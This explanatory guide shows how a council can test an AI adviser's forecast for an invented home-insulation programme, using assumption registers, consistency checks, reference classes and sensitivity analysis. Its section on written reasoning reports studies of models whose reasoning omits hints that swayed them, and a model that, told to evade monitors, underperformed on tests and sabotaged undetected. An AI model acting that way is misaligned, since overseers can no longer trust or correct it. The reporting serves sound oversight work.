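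Changing one row at a time never takes the forecast below 8,000 homes, but changing two together can. In 18 months, 34 crews would complete only 6,977 homes. An assumption can also fail by more than its range allows. The adviser who expected contracts to take eight months left only 16 working months, which is outside the range in row 3 and enough to miss the target. That adviser would want to change the range itself, and can find the specific number to dispute in the register.

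The "depends on" column shows which rows are linked, so that readers don't treat them as separate. For example, signing up more crews may take longer, and the last few crews may be less experienced and work more slowly. Crews who rush may fail more inspections.

### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

The adviser knew about all five of these choices, but other assumptions are harder to find. Dewar and colleagues distinguished unrecognised assumptions, which the planners have not noticed, from suppressed ones, which they know about but leave out. For example, an unstated assumption in one Army plan was that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. The insulation plan may likewise assume that the programme's budget will survive the next city election, something the mayor's staff may prefer not to put in writing.

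One way to find hidden assumptions is to list what the plan says the organisation will do and ask what it must believe about the world for each action to make sense. Dewar and colleagues found choices more revealing than promises of quality. For example, "We will start with terraced houses" suggests a belief that terraces are quick to insulate or that their owners are keen, whereas "We will do excellent work" suggests very little because any organisation would plan to do good work.

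Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), a blog summary of Dewar's book, gives a version of this test in which "will" marks a belief about the world and "must" marks a belief about the organisation's own abilities and limits. In the insulation plan, "demand will grow as neighbours see the results" would be an assumption about households, and "each crew must finish twelve homes a month" would be one about crews. The blog also recommends tracing every action back to a belief that justifies it, and treating an expensive action with no such link as a warning sign. The 1993 report includes only the search for what the organisation "will do". Both word searches miss assumptions that nobody wrote down.

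Asking people uncovers more assumptions than reading the plan alone. For the Army plan, Dewar and colleagues read the documents, interviewed the people who wrote them and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Eight of these were not explicit in the documents. Dewar later recommended showing the finished list to newcomers and telling them that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because outsiders often notice something obvious that is missing.

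The RAND team also used an exercise to find changes that could upset the plan. They told 16 participants, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army was now for. Fourteen completed all three rounds. A council could adapt this by asking a few builders and housing officers to imagine waking when the programme ends. They would write ten questions to help them guess whether it had met its target. If someone asks whether the main contractor went bankrupt and the register doesn't cover that, it is missing an assumption.

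Planning can create assumptions too. Dewar described a company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factory in a novel way, and so depends on deliveries of new equipment and on stable interest rates. Similarly, a city that hires 40 crews at once may push up installers' wages, which would not have been a concern under a smaller programme.

The evidence that these techniques work comes from the people who developed them. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove a planning method effective in the short term, and judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. Dewar reported that a typical application found at least one or two hidden assumptions that were load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans relied on continued economic growth, shortly before the market turned. The techniques probably do find some hidden assumptions,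 but there is no count of the ones they missed.

### Asking an AI adviser for the register

A council can ask an AI adviser for the register before or after the forecast. Asking first makes it harder to choose values that produce a convenient total, although the adviser can still roughly work out the total before answering. The register may also turn out to be a general list of risks that the forecast never uses. Asking afterwards should produce entries closer to what the forecast used, but the adviser may write a plausible justification for a number it reached some other way. In either case, the council has to check that the forecast came from the entries.

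Another option is to ask for several readings of the plan, each with its own answer. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this for questions about short passages and databases. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model first reasoned about what the user might mean, then gave up to five interpretations with an answer to each. Training rewarded the model for finding more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for giving fewer wrong or unnecessary answers to clear ones. Saparina and Lapata supplied the valid answers but did not have to write the interpretations.

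After training on database questions, the model found every valid reading for 74.1% of the ambiguous ones, up from 3.8% with the same instructions and no training. GPT-5.4 scored 16.0% at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.5%. The trained model scored 49.1% on a different set of databases that were not in its training. Asking the untrained model the ordinary question ten times and pooling the answers never found every reading of an ambiguous database question. A council that gets the same forecast ten times should not conclude that its plan has only one reading.

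Even after training, the model often treated clear questions as ambiguous. Only about 41% of its answers to clear questions about passages matched the correct one, both before and after training, because it often offered unnecessary alternatives. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are safer than a silent guess. That is reasonable when a user can dismiss them quickly, but less so when each one adds a page to a council's papers.

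In the same study, the untrained model found every valid answer for 35.8% of the ambiguous passage questions when it had to reason about possible meanings before listing its answers, compared with 14.6% when it listed them straight away. On database questions, the share rose only from 0.8% to 2.3%. This gives some support to asking for the register before the answer, but the experiment involved one small model and did not test a register written afterward.

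Listing separate readings works better for ambiguous wording than for uncertain quantities. The database questions had at most three valid answers each, but the insulation register gives 32 combinations even if each row is limited to its low or high end. The council could first ask for the possible readings of "insulated", with a forecast for each, and choose one reading. It could then ask for the register, then for the forecast, and finally for anything the adviser used that is not in the register. It should keep the original register so that later changes are visible. Saparina and Lapata did not test forecasts of plans, so this order is a judgement.

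### Assumptions inside the formula

Even a careful register can miss assumptions built into the structure of the calculation. The insulation formula takes the smaller of total demand and total capacity over the whole programme, so it assumes that households sign up early enough to keep the crews busy. If households sign up slowly and the crews have only half the work they could do for the first six working months, the city insulates 1,368 fewer homes, 8,208 in total. This happens even though take-up still reaches 35% and the values in every other row stay the same.

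The treatment of failed inspections is also structural, but it makes the forecast too low. If crews return to every failed home and a repair takes half as long as a new job, the programme completes about 9,834 homes instead of 9,576. Changing the pass rate in row 5 would not reveal this, because the formula would still discard every home that failed.

The adviser can expose such assumptions by printing the formula above the register and writing a sentence about each operation in it. The sentence for "the smaller of" would cover when households sign up, and the one for multiplying by the pass rate would cover repairs. For a computer model, the UK template's field for the line of code helps if the reviewer also goes through the code and checks which row justifies each line. If an AI adviser gives only a number and a few paragraphs, the council has no formula to inspect, so it should ask the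 adviser to write one out and recalculate the forecast from it.

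## Checking that the stated assumptions produced the forecast

To check whether the adviser chose the number first and wrote the register to fit it, the council can recompute the forecast from the register, change an entry to see whether the forecast changes accordingly, and compare the adviser's answers to related questions.

### Rebuilding the forecast from the register

Someone other than the adviser calculates the forecast from the formula and the register, without having seen the adviser's total. In the invented insulation programme, the register's entries give 9,576 homes. If the adviser had told the council 9,900, the extra 324 homes would have come from a choice missing from the register.

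The gap of 324 homes shows the net effect of what is missing, but not what is missing. Either a pass rate of about 98% instead of 95% or a pace of about 12.4 homes per crew per month instead of 12 would account for all of it. Repairing failed homes, if each repair took half as long as a new job, would account for 258. The adviser has to explain what caused the gap and then correct the register.

The person rebuilding the forecast should not try to improve it. A colleague who takes for granted that crews return to failed homes may add the repairs without noticing, which would shrink the gap to 66. It is safer to stop at each step the register doesn't settle and write down the question.

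A register can also reproduce the forecast total when the adviser used different assumptions to calculate it. Suppose the adviser assumed 42 crews working for 20 months, but entered 40 crews and 21 months because the council had papers to support those figures. Both pairs come to 840 crew-months, so the rebuilt forecast is exactly 9,576. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties of the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. It can look sufficient even when the model answered straight from the question. Rebuilding the forecast tests only whether the register is sufficient.

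### Changing one entry

If the number of crews falls from 40 to 34, the forecast should fall to about 8,140. The adviser who was really using 20 months would answer 7,752, which exposes the substitution that rebuilding missed. An adviser who still answers 9,576 was not using the number of crews. By the same logic, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats a statement in a model's reasoning as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

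The one exception is that raising take-up from 35% to 45% leaves the forecast at 9,576, because the crews cannot insulate any more homes. Lowering take-up to 28% does change the forecast, cutting it to 8,400. The council should therefore try both ends of an entry's range before concluding that the adviser ignored it.

Changing two entries together can reveal that an adviser is guessing at effects. Cutting take-up to 28% lowers the forecast by 1,176 homes, and cutting the crews to 34 lowers it by 1,436, so an adviser who adds the two losses would answer 6,964. The formula gives 8,140, because 34 crews can reach only that many of the 8,400 willing households. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises most earlier tests of models' explanations for varying one concept at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures how the concepts interact.

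With an AI adviser, the council learns more by changing the evidence than by changing the register. A model that receives the formula and a register listing 34 crews will probably answer 8,140 however it reached its first forecast, so the answer shows only that it can apply the formula. To change the evidence, the council can start a fresh conversation, supply the original papers but with contractors' letters that offer 34 crews, and ask for a forecast without showing the register. It should run the original and altered papers several times each, because the same question can get different answers, and disregard any shift in the forecast that is no larger than this ordinary variation.

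### Comparing forecasts of related events

Some advisers give probabilities without a formula, so no one can recompute them. Their answers to related questions must still obey the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten of these rules into automatic tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

The following invented figures violate one rule. In separate conversations, the city's adviser gives a 60% chance of signing the contracts on time, an 80% chance of reaching 8,000 homes if they are signed on time, and a 30% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of reaching 8,000 homes should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, but when asked directly, the adviser says 70%. At least one of the four answers must be wrong, though the check can't show which. This check applies the rebuilding test to probabilities, and the unexplained gap is 10 percentage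 points instead of 324 homes.

Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The adviser in the paired-question test gave 70% for success and 45% for failure. At those odds, a gambler could sell the adviser two bets that each pay $1 if correct, one on success for 70 cents and one on failure for 45 cents, collecting $1.15 and paying out $1 whatever happened. The study's measure is more elaborate and penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed between 18% and 66% of the time, depending on the rule and the source of the questions.

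Paleka and colleagues then compared several forecasters' consistency with their accuracy, measured by the Brier score. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Rule | What it requires in the insulation example | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of reaching and missing 8,000 homes add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
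| Paraphrase | Rewording the question leaves the answer unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Reaching 9,000 homes is no likelier than reaching 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | Chance of timely contracts × chance of success given timely contracts = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | The direct answer matches the sum over timely and late contracts | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional rule was the best guide to accuracy on the market questions and among the best on the news questions. Negation, the simplest check, was a poor guide on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models and attributed part of the link between consistency and accuracy to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

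Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to fit one rule, neither its accuracy nor its performance on the other rules reliably improved. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is coherent but inaccurate because he is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Among the 15 models they tested on share prices, however, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers about ten times less coherent. A council should therefore keep the rest of its brief identical when it asks related questions.

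Newer models can do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran the expected-evidence check on seven models, which had to infer something hidden, such as whether a news source was careful, from a short set of records. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the sums of their own parts by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, the answers with large gaps were further from the truth, typically two to five times as far. A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecast, but the sum of the parts is not necessarily better. It was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

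Knowing the reasons behind conflicting forecasts helps to reconcile them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave groups of related questions to a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the news. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved its Brier score by 2.8%. A second model, trained to read the reasoning behind all the forecasts in a group and revise them together, improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so extra computation alone can help considerably. Still, the written reasoning evidently contained useful information that the probabilities did not.

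### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading the adviser's reasoning would be easier for the council than running these tests. Many AI models write out a chain of thought before answering, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models' reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not a sign of openness. When training led models to rely more on hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

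Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Models mentioned an influential hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion, so a mayor's remark that she expects 10,000 homes may change the forecast without appearing in the explanation. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a council sees. These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

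*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without an artificial, planted hint. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time.

The closest evidence on forecasting comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 354 questions with news articles to a small model trained for forecasting, then removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The true rate at which articles affect the forecast without changing the stated reasoning could be higher or lower. With only three runs per prompt, some of the five-point shifts were probably chance,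 and a comparison of wording can miss a change to one important number.

The model disclosed its use of false evidence much more often. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article into each of 489 prompts, the model accepted and cited the article on 81.2% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have seen the misleading article, but might have missed the influence of an ordinary source.

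Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. This model had in effect settled on an answer before it wrote much of its explanation.

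This may be less of a problem when the model has to reason its way to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. Multiplying crews by months takes some reasoning, but a model can write "70% likely" without any.

Developers have also become more cautious about relying on written reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions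 less often than its predecessor. It also concluded that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought. A model advising a city has no instruction to hide anything, but these findings give the council even less reason to accept its explanation untested.

Changing an entry doesn't depend on the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a monitor could identify which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A council can likewise find out that its forecast depends on the contractors' letters without knowing how the model uses them.

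### Computing the forecast in code

The adviser can avoid part of the problem by writing the forecast as a short program and running it. Young describes an earlier method, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and the answer comes from running the program, so the steps the reader sees are the ones that produced the answer. For the insulation programme, the code is the three-line formula with the register's values in it. Anyone can rerun it, change 40 to 34 and get 8,140. If the adviser then reports "about 9,900, given the team's enthusiasm", a reader can easily trace the extra 324 homes to that adjustment.

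Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols. A program can compute how many homes 34 crews will insulate, but not whether a new mayor will keep the programme.

The code can also contain choices that a reader may overlook. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), on statistical programs written by language models, gives the example of two standard formulas for random counts, the Poisson and the negative binomial. Swapping one for the other changes only one term in the program, but it changes how widely the counts can vary. If the adviser made this swap for the number of homes each crew completes in a month, the average could stay at 12 while the chance of a very bad month changed considerably.

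The main limitation is that the program does not check its inputs. An adviser who wants a total above 8,000 can try different values until the code produces one, then enter those values in the register. The forecast would pass the rebuilding and entry-changing tests, because the entries did produce it. Honest advisers can get the inputs wrong too. In Potash's experiment, the models were nearly exact when the records stated every probability, but when the records used words such as "usually", the typical error in a component was large enough to turn a true 50% into about 66%. Part of that error comes from the vagueness of the words, which is also a problem for an adviser who reads "crews usually finish on time" in a city's plan. Even if the code multiplies correctly, the forecast still depends on a figure of 12 homes per crew per month that comes from one contractor's records.

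## Setting values and ranges from plans already carried out

In the invented insulation register, the figure of 21 working months comes from the city's own timetable, and the 95% pass rate is the adviser's opinion. Results from similar programmes elsewhere would be a better basis for both. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster predicts a plan's results from those of a group of comparable plans that people have already carried out (the reference class). According to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined the idea in 1979. They called it the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which builds a forecast from the plan's own steps, as the insulation formula does.

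### Ten earlier programmes

The city has 24 months, so the months left for the work depend on how long it takes to hire crews and sign contracts. The adviser chooses a class of past programmes, such as city insulation programmes that relied on outside contractors, and records how long each one's contract stage was expected to take when the council voted and how long it took. The class should include programmes that went badly, though their records are often the hardest to get. The ten programmes used here are invented.

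| Programme | Crews | Planned contract stage (months) | Actual (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 18 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 14 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| G | 35 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| H | 45 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| I | 38 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| J | 50 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Next, the adviser places the new plan in this distribution. The median delay is two months. Adding it to the city's planned three months leaves 19 working months, and the forecast falls from 9,576 homes to 8,664. Without the smallest and largest delays, the range is zero to five months, which leaves 16 to 21 working months, so the adviser's original 21 is now the most favourable value. At 16 months the programme misses its target.

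That range contains at least eight of the ten past delays, but it has less than an 80% chance of containing the next one. A new delay could fall in any of eleven places among the ten ranked ones: below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the nine gaps between them. If the new programme resembles the old ones, each place is equally likely. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest delay covers seven of the gaps, so its chance is about 7 in 11, or 64%. The full span, from one month early to seven months late, has about an 82% chance of containing the new delay.

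Finally, the adviser asks whether this plan is more or less risky than the others in its class. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this step can reintroduce optimism unless objective evidence supports the adjustment. If the purchasing office says it is quicker than most, the adviser should ask for the dates of its last few contracts. Any adjustment should have its own row in the register.

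Forecasters more often apply the method to a plan's final result than to one entry. Suppose similar programmes typically insulated 80% of the homes that their advisers forecast. The council would then reduce its 9,576 homes to about 7,660. This overall correction allows for problems that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't identify which entry is wrong. The council can use it to check the corrected register, but applying both corrections in full would count the effect of late contracts twice, because the 80% already includes it.

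### How wrong past forecasts have been

Most of the evidence on past plans comes from large transport projects. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), studied 258 of them, worth US$90 billion, and found that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. A companion paper, *How common and how large are cost overruns in transport infrastructure projects?*, puts the average overrun at 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Overruns also varied widely within each type. For bridges and tunnels the standard deviation was 62 percentage points, so adding 34% to every estimate would still leave many of them far off.

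Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that error could not explain the underestimates, and that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, or lying. Random mistakes should produce underruns about as often as overruns, and forecasters should learn from them. But honest optimism would also produce errors mainly in one direction. Project selection would too, because a government that picks the projects that look cheapest will tend to pick those with estimates that are too low, even if estimates overall err equally in both directions. The overruns are good evidence that forecasts need correcting, but they can't show how many forecasters lied.

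In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) gave an average overrun of 28%, with 86% of projects over budget, and wrote that larger datasets, the latest with 2,062 projects, had confirmed the original results. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) quotes a finding by Flyvbjerg and Bester that types of project with large cost overruns also tend to fall well short of their promised benefits. An adviser who finds that similar programmes cost more than planned should therefore check whether their take-up was also lower than planned.

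Much of the 2018 paper responds to two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had objected to the baseline from which Flyvbjerg's team measured overruns. The team used the budget at the time of the decision to build. The critics said that this could inflate overruns and preferred the budget at the signing of contracts, which comes later and is usually closer to the final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but that overruns measured from the earlier budget show whether decision-makers had accurate information when they approved the project. They also cited a study by Love in which 95% of 58 Australian projects exceeded even their contract budgets.

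The reply is convincing for a council that has yet to vote. Suppose the contract stage took seven months. The timetable at the vote allowed three, and a later revision allowed six. The delay is four months by the first timetable and one by the second, but the council had only the first when it voted. An adviser who mixes delays measured against original and revised timetables in one reference class will get a meaningless average.

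Researchers continued to disagree about the causes. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argued that flawed methods had produced the data behind the optimism explanation. Other researchers put more weight on complexity and ordinary error, and Cantarelli and colleagues report that some have found pessimistic estimates. The cause matters less for setting a range, because a record of contracts running two months late is useful whatever made them late.

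### Uplifts in UK government guidance

The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on public spending, defines optimism bias as a demonstrated, systematic tendency to be over-optimistic about key assumptions. It requires officials to correct for this explicitly at the outset by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. The increase to a cost estimate is called an uplift.

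Officials should base the size of the correction on their own organisation's average past error, the difference between expected and actual values. In the ten invented programmes, the average delay is 2.1 months, close to the median of two. Organisations without such records can use the standard percentages in the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance*. For transport, the UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* reports that researchers calculate uplifts by comparing final results with the estimates at different approval points. A project can therefore use the uplift for its stage, which avoids much of the disagreement over baselines.

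*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a real rail scheme whose promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, making about £319 million. A comparison with 46 similar rail projects suggested that this was too little. Cantarelli and colleagues cite rail figures from Flyvbjerg showing that an even chance of staying within budget requires an uplift of 40%, and a 90% chance requires 68%. Those uplifts would raise the scheme's base cost to £357 million and £428 million.

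The Green Book tells officials to reduce the uplift proportionately as they identify a project's specific risks and pay to prevent them. For example, if the city signed its contracts before the council's vote, it could drop most of the allowance for late contracts. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has a statistical rule for how much a given precaution should reduce an uplift. A sponsor who wants a smaller number can therefore list precautions until the uplift nearly disappears.

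### Whether uplifts made forecasts better

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large UK transport projects approved after the government made the method mandatory in 2003. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. Each project was meant to have an even chance of staying within its budget, and 62% did. Of 68 US projects that relied on simulations of cost risk instead, 53% stayed within budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time.

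These results are encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The earlier review was not limited to transport. Park's budgets included contingency allowances, so a larger allowance would reduce the measured overrun even if the project cost just as much, which would improve forecasting but not cost control. Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases that came before the design was complete, which is when much of the increase happens. Finally, 62% of 39 projects is only 24, and if each had an even chance, a result at least that good would occur about one time in ten.

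A more generous budget might also encourage people to spend it. Park's figures give some evidence against this, since half of the UK projects finished at least 4.8% under budget, which would be unlikely if managers routinely spent the whole allowance. But the figures can't show whether those projects would have cost even less with smaller budgets. Cantarelli and colleagues call for research that follows projects after an uplift, and suggest that a compromise of 20% or 30% could be the worst outcome, too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to encourage additions to the project. The UK government tries to limit the temptation by telling officials, in most cases, not to give the contingency money directly to the project. Similarly, the insulation programme's manager could work to a three-month contract stage while the council plans for five months.

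Other evaluations have had mixed results. In Cantarelli and colleagues' review, the method improved cost forecasts for public buildings in Turkey, while a study in Iceland found that road officials already forecast well enough without it. Themsen, who followed a large Danish project over several years, found no improvement and blamed the politics around the estimates. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would screen out some loss-making dams but also reject some worthwhile ones, so correcting for optimism can make a forecast too pessimistic.

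### The class is also a choice

Choosing a different class of programmes can change whether the insulation plan is forecast to succeed. Four of the ten invented programmes hired at least 35 crews, as this city intends to. Their median delay is four months, which leaves 17 working months and gives a forecast of 7,752 homes, so the plan would fail. The six smaller programmes have a median delay of half a month, which gives a forecast of 9,348 homes. An adviser can defend using the four larger programmes because they are closer in size to the city's, or using all ten because four cases are very few.

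A study of 52 real projects, cited by Cantarelli and colleagues, found the same trade-off. Matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate, but the smaller classes made them less reliable. One remedy is to keep the larger class and give more weight to the most similar cases, though someone still has to judge how similar the cases are. Nobody seems to have measured how much managers' choices of class differ when they work from the same records.

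The reference class should therefore have its own row in the register, listing the rule for including programmes, the alternatives and the forecast each would give. The adviser should write the rule before seeing the delays, or have someone who doesn't know the delays choose the programmes. This matters even more with an AI adviser, because the models in Cho and Koshiyama's test repeated any base rate they were given, so the choice of class largely determines the forecast.

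Some plans have no obvious class of past projects to compare them with. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposed comparing it with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. That is better than nothing, but deciding which projects are similarly novel takes a lot of judgement. Sponsors also tend to think their own project is more unusual than it is. It helps to look for a class for each entry separately. If the city wanted to use a new insulating material, the adviser might learn little from past programmes about how fast crews could install it, but could still learn how long cities take to sign contracts. The adviser could then use a wide range for the crews' pace and run a pilot in a few streets to narrow it.

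### Scoring entries as they come true

The council can judge its adviser's forecasting before 24 months have passed. It will know the length of the contract stage when the contracts are signed, and the crews' pace and pass rate after a few months of work. For the council to score the forecasts, the adviser has to state in advance how and when each entry will be measured, and how likely its range is to contain the result.

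Counting how many results fall inside their ranges is too simple, because an adviser could pass by making every range enormous. A better rule for an 80% range, with a 10% chance of a result on either side, is:

Score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the result falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Extending one end of the range by a month always adds one point, but saves ten points if the result lies at least a month beyond that end. The extension is worthwhile only if the chance of such a result is more than 10%, so the adviser does best by giving an honest range.

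The first adviser's range of 18 to 22 working months implies a contract stage of two to six months. If that is treated as an 80% range, the adviser scores 4, the width of the range, if contracts take five months, and 4 + 10 = 14 if they take seven. The full range of the ten past programmes, two to ten months, would score 8 either way. Dividing the adviser's score by the score from past programmes gives 0.5 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. A ratio below 1 means the adviser did better than the record alone. Ratios also let the council compare entries in different units, such as months and homes per crew.

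The council should also note whether each result was better or worse for the plan than the adviser's single value. If every value were equally likely to prove too favourable or too unfavourable, and the entries were independent, all five would prove too favourable in only one programme in 32, on average. The insulation entries are linked, so it would happen more often. A consistent pattern over ten programmes would therefore be much stronger evidence about an adviser than the result of one, which is weak evidence.

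Some entries need a rule for when not to score them. If the council cuts the programme to 30 crews after reading the register, it should void the forecast of 40 rather than count it as wrong. The council can score an entry about what happens if the main contractor goes bankrupt only if the contractor does go bankrupt. It should also keep separate scores for each type of entry, because a good record on contracts is little evidence of an adviser's skill at predicting take-up. After several programmes, the same records will give the city its own average errors, which the Green Book recommends over standard percentages.

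## Testing which assumptions the forecast depends on

Once every entry in the register has a range, the adviser can work out which entries the forecast depends on. This is sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a result. Uncertainty analysis only measures how uncertain the result is. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers often confuse the two.

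### One entry at a time

In the most common test, the adviser moves one entry to the end of its range, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the forecast. The table shows the results for the low ends of the ranges in the invented insulation register. The switching value in the last column is the value at which the forecast equals the target of 8,000 homes if every other entry stays the same.

| Entry | Value | Low end | Forecast at low end | Homes lost | Switching value |
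|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 40 | 34 | 8,140 | 1,436 | 33.4 |
| Working months | 21 | 18 | 8,208 | 1,368 | 17.5 |
| Homes per crew per month | 12 | 10.5 | 8,379 | 1,197 | 10.0 |
| Take-up | 35% | 28% | 8,400 | 1,176 | 26.7% |
| Pass rate | 95% | 85% | 8,568 | 1,008 | 79% |

Every forecast is above 8,000, and every switching value is below the low end of its range. The adviser could honestly tell the council that the plan had passed all five tests.

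Switching values are easy to calculate, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on them. They are also easy to discuss. A council may struggle to say whether 40 crews is the right estimate but have a firm view on whether the city could end up with fewer than 34. But each switching value holds only while the other entries keep their original values. For example, with the two-month delay typical of the ten past programmes, the switching value for crews rises from 33.4 to 36.9, which is well inside the range of 34 to 42.

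The result depends as much on the ranges as on the calculation. The register's low end of 18 working months passes, but the low end of 16 from the past programmes fails even if no other entry changes.

### Two entries at a time

Each cell in the next table gives the forecast when the entries in its row and column are both at their low ends.

| | 18 months | 10.5 homes | 85% pass rate | 28% take-up |
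|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 crews | 6,977 | 7,122 | 7,283 | 8,140 |
| 18 months | – | 7,182 | 7,344 | 8,208 |
| 10.5 homes | – | – | 7,497 | 8,379 |
| 85% pass rate | – | – | – | 8,400 |

The original forecast exceeded the target by 1,576 homes. No single low value uses up that margin, but any two low capacity entries do, so all six pairs of capacity entries miss the target. The four pairs that combine low take-up with one low capacity entry still meet it, because the forecast is the smaller of demand and capacity, and both stay above 8,000.

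The first table would have misled a council that used it to decide which entries to investigate. It ranks take-up above the pass rate because lowering take-up reduces the number of homes more. But a low pass rate makes the plan fail when combined with an unfavourable value for any other capacity entry, while no value of take-up within its range can change the verdict.

The values don't have to be extreme for the plan to fail. With 36 crews and 19 months, the city completes 7,798 homes.

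Testing pairs becomes laborious as the register grows, since 5 entries make 10 pairs but 20 make 190. It also misses failures that occur only when three entries are wrong together, as Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*. To find those failures, the adviser has to run the plan through many combinations that each set a value for every entry.

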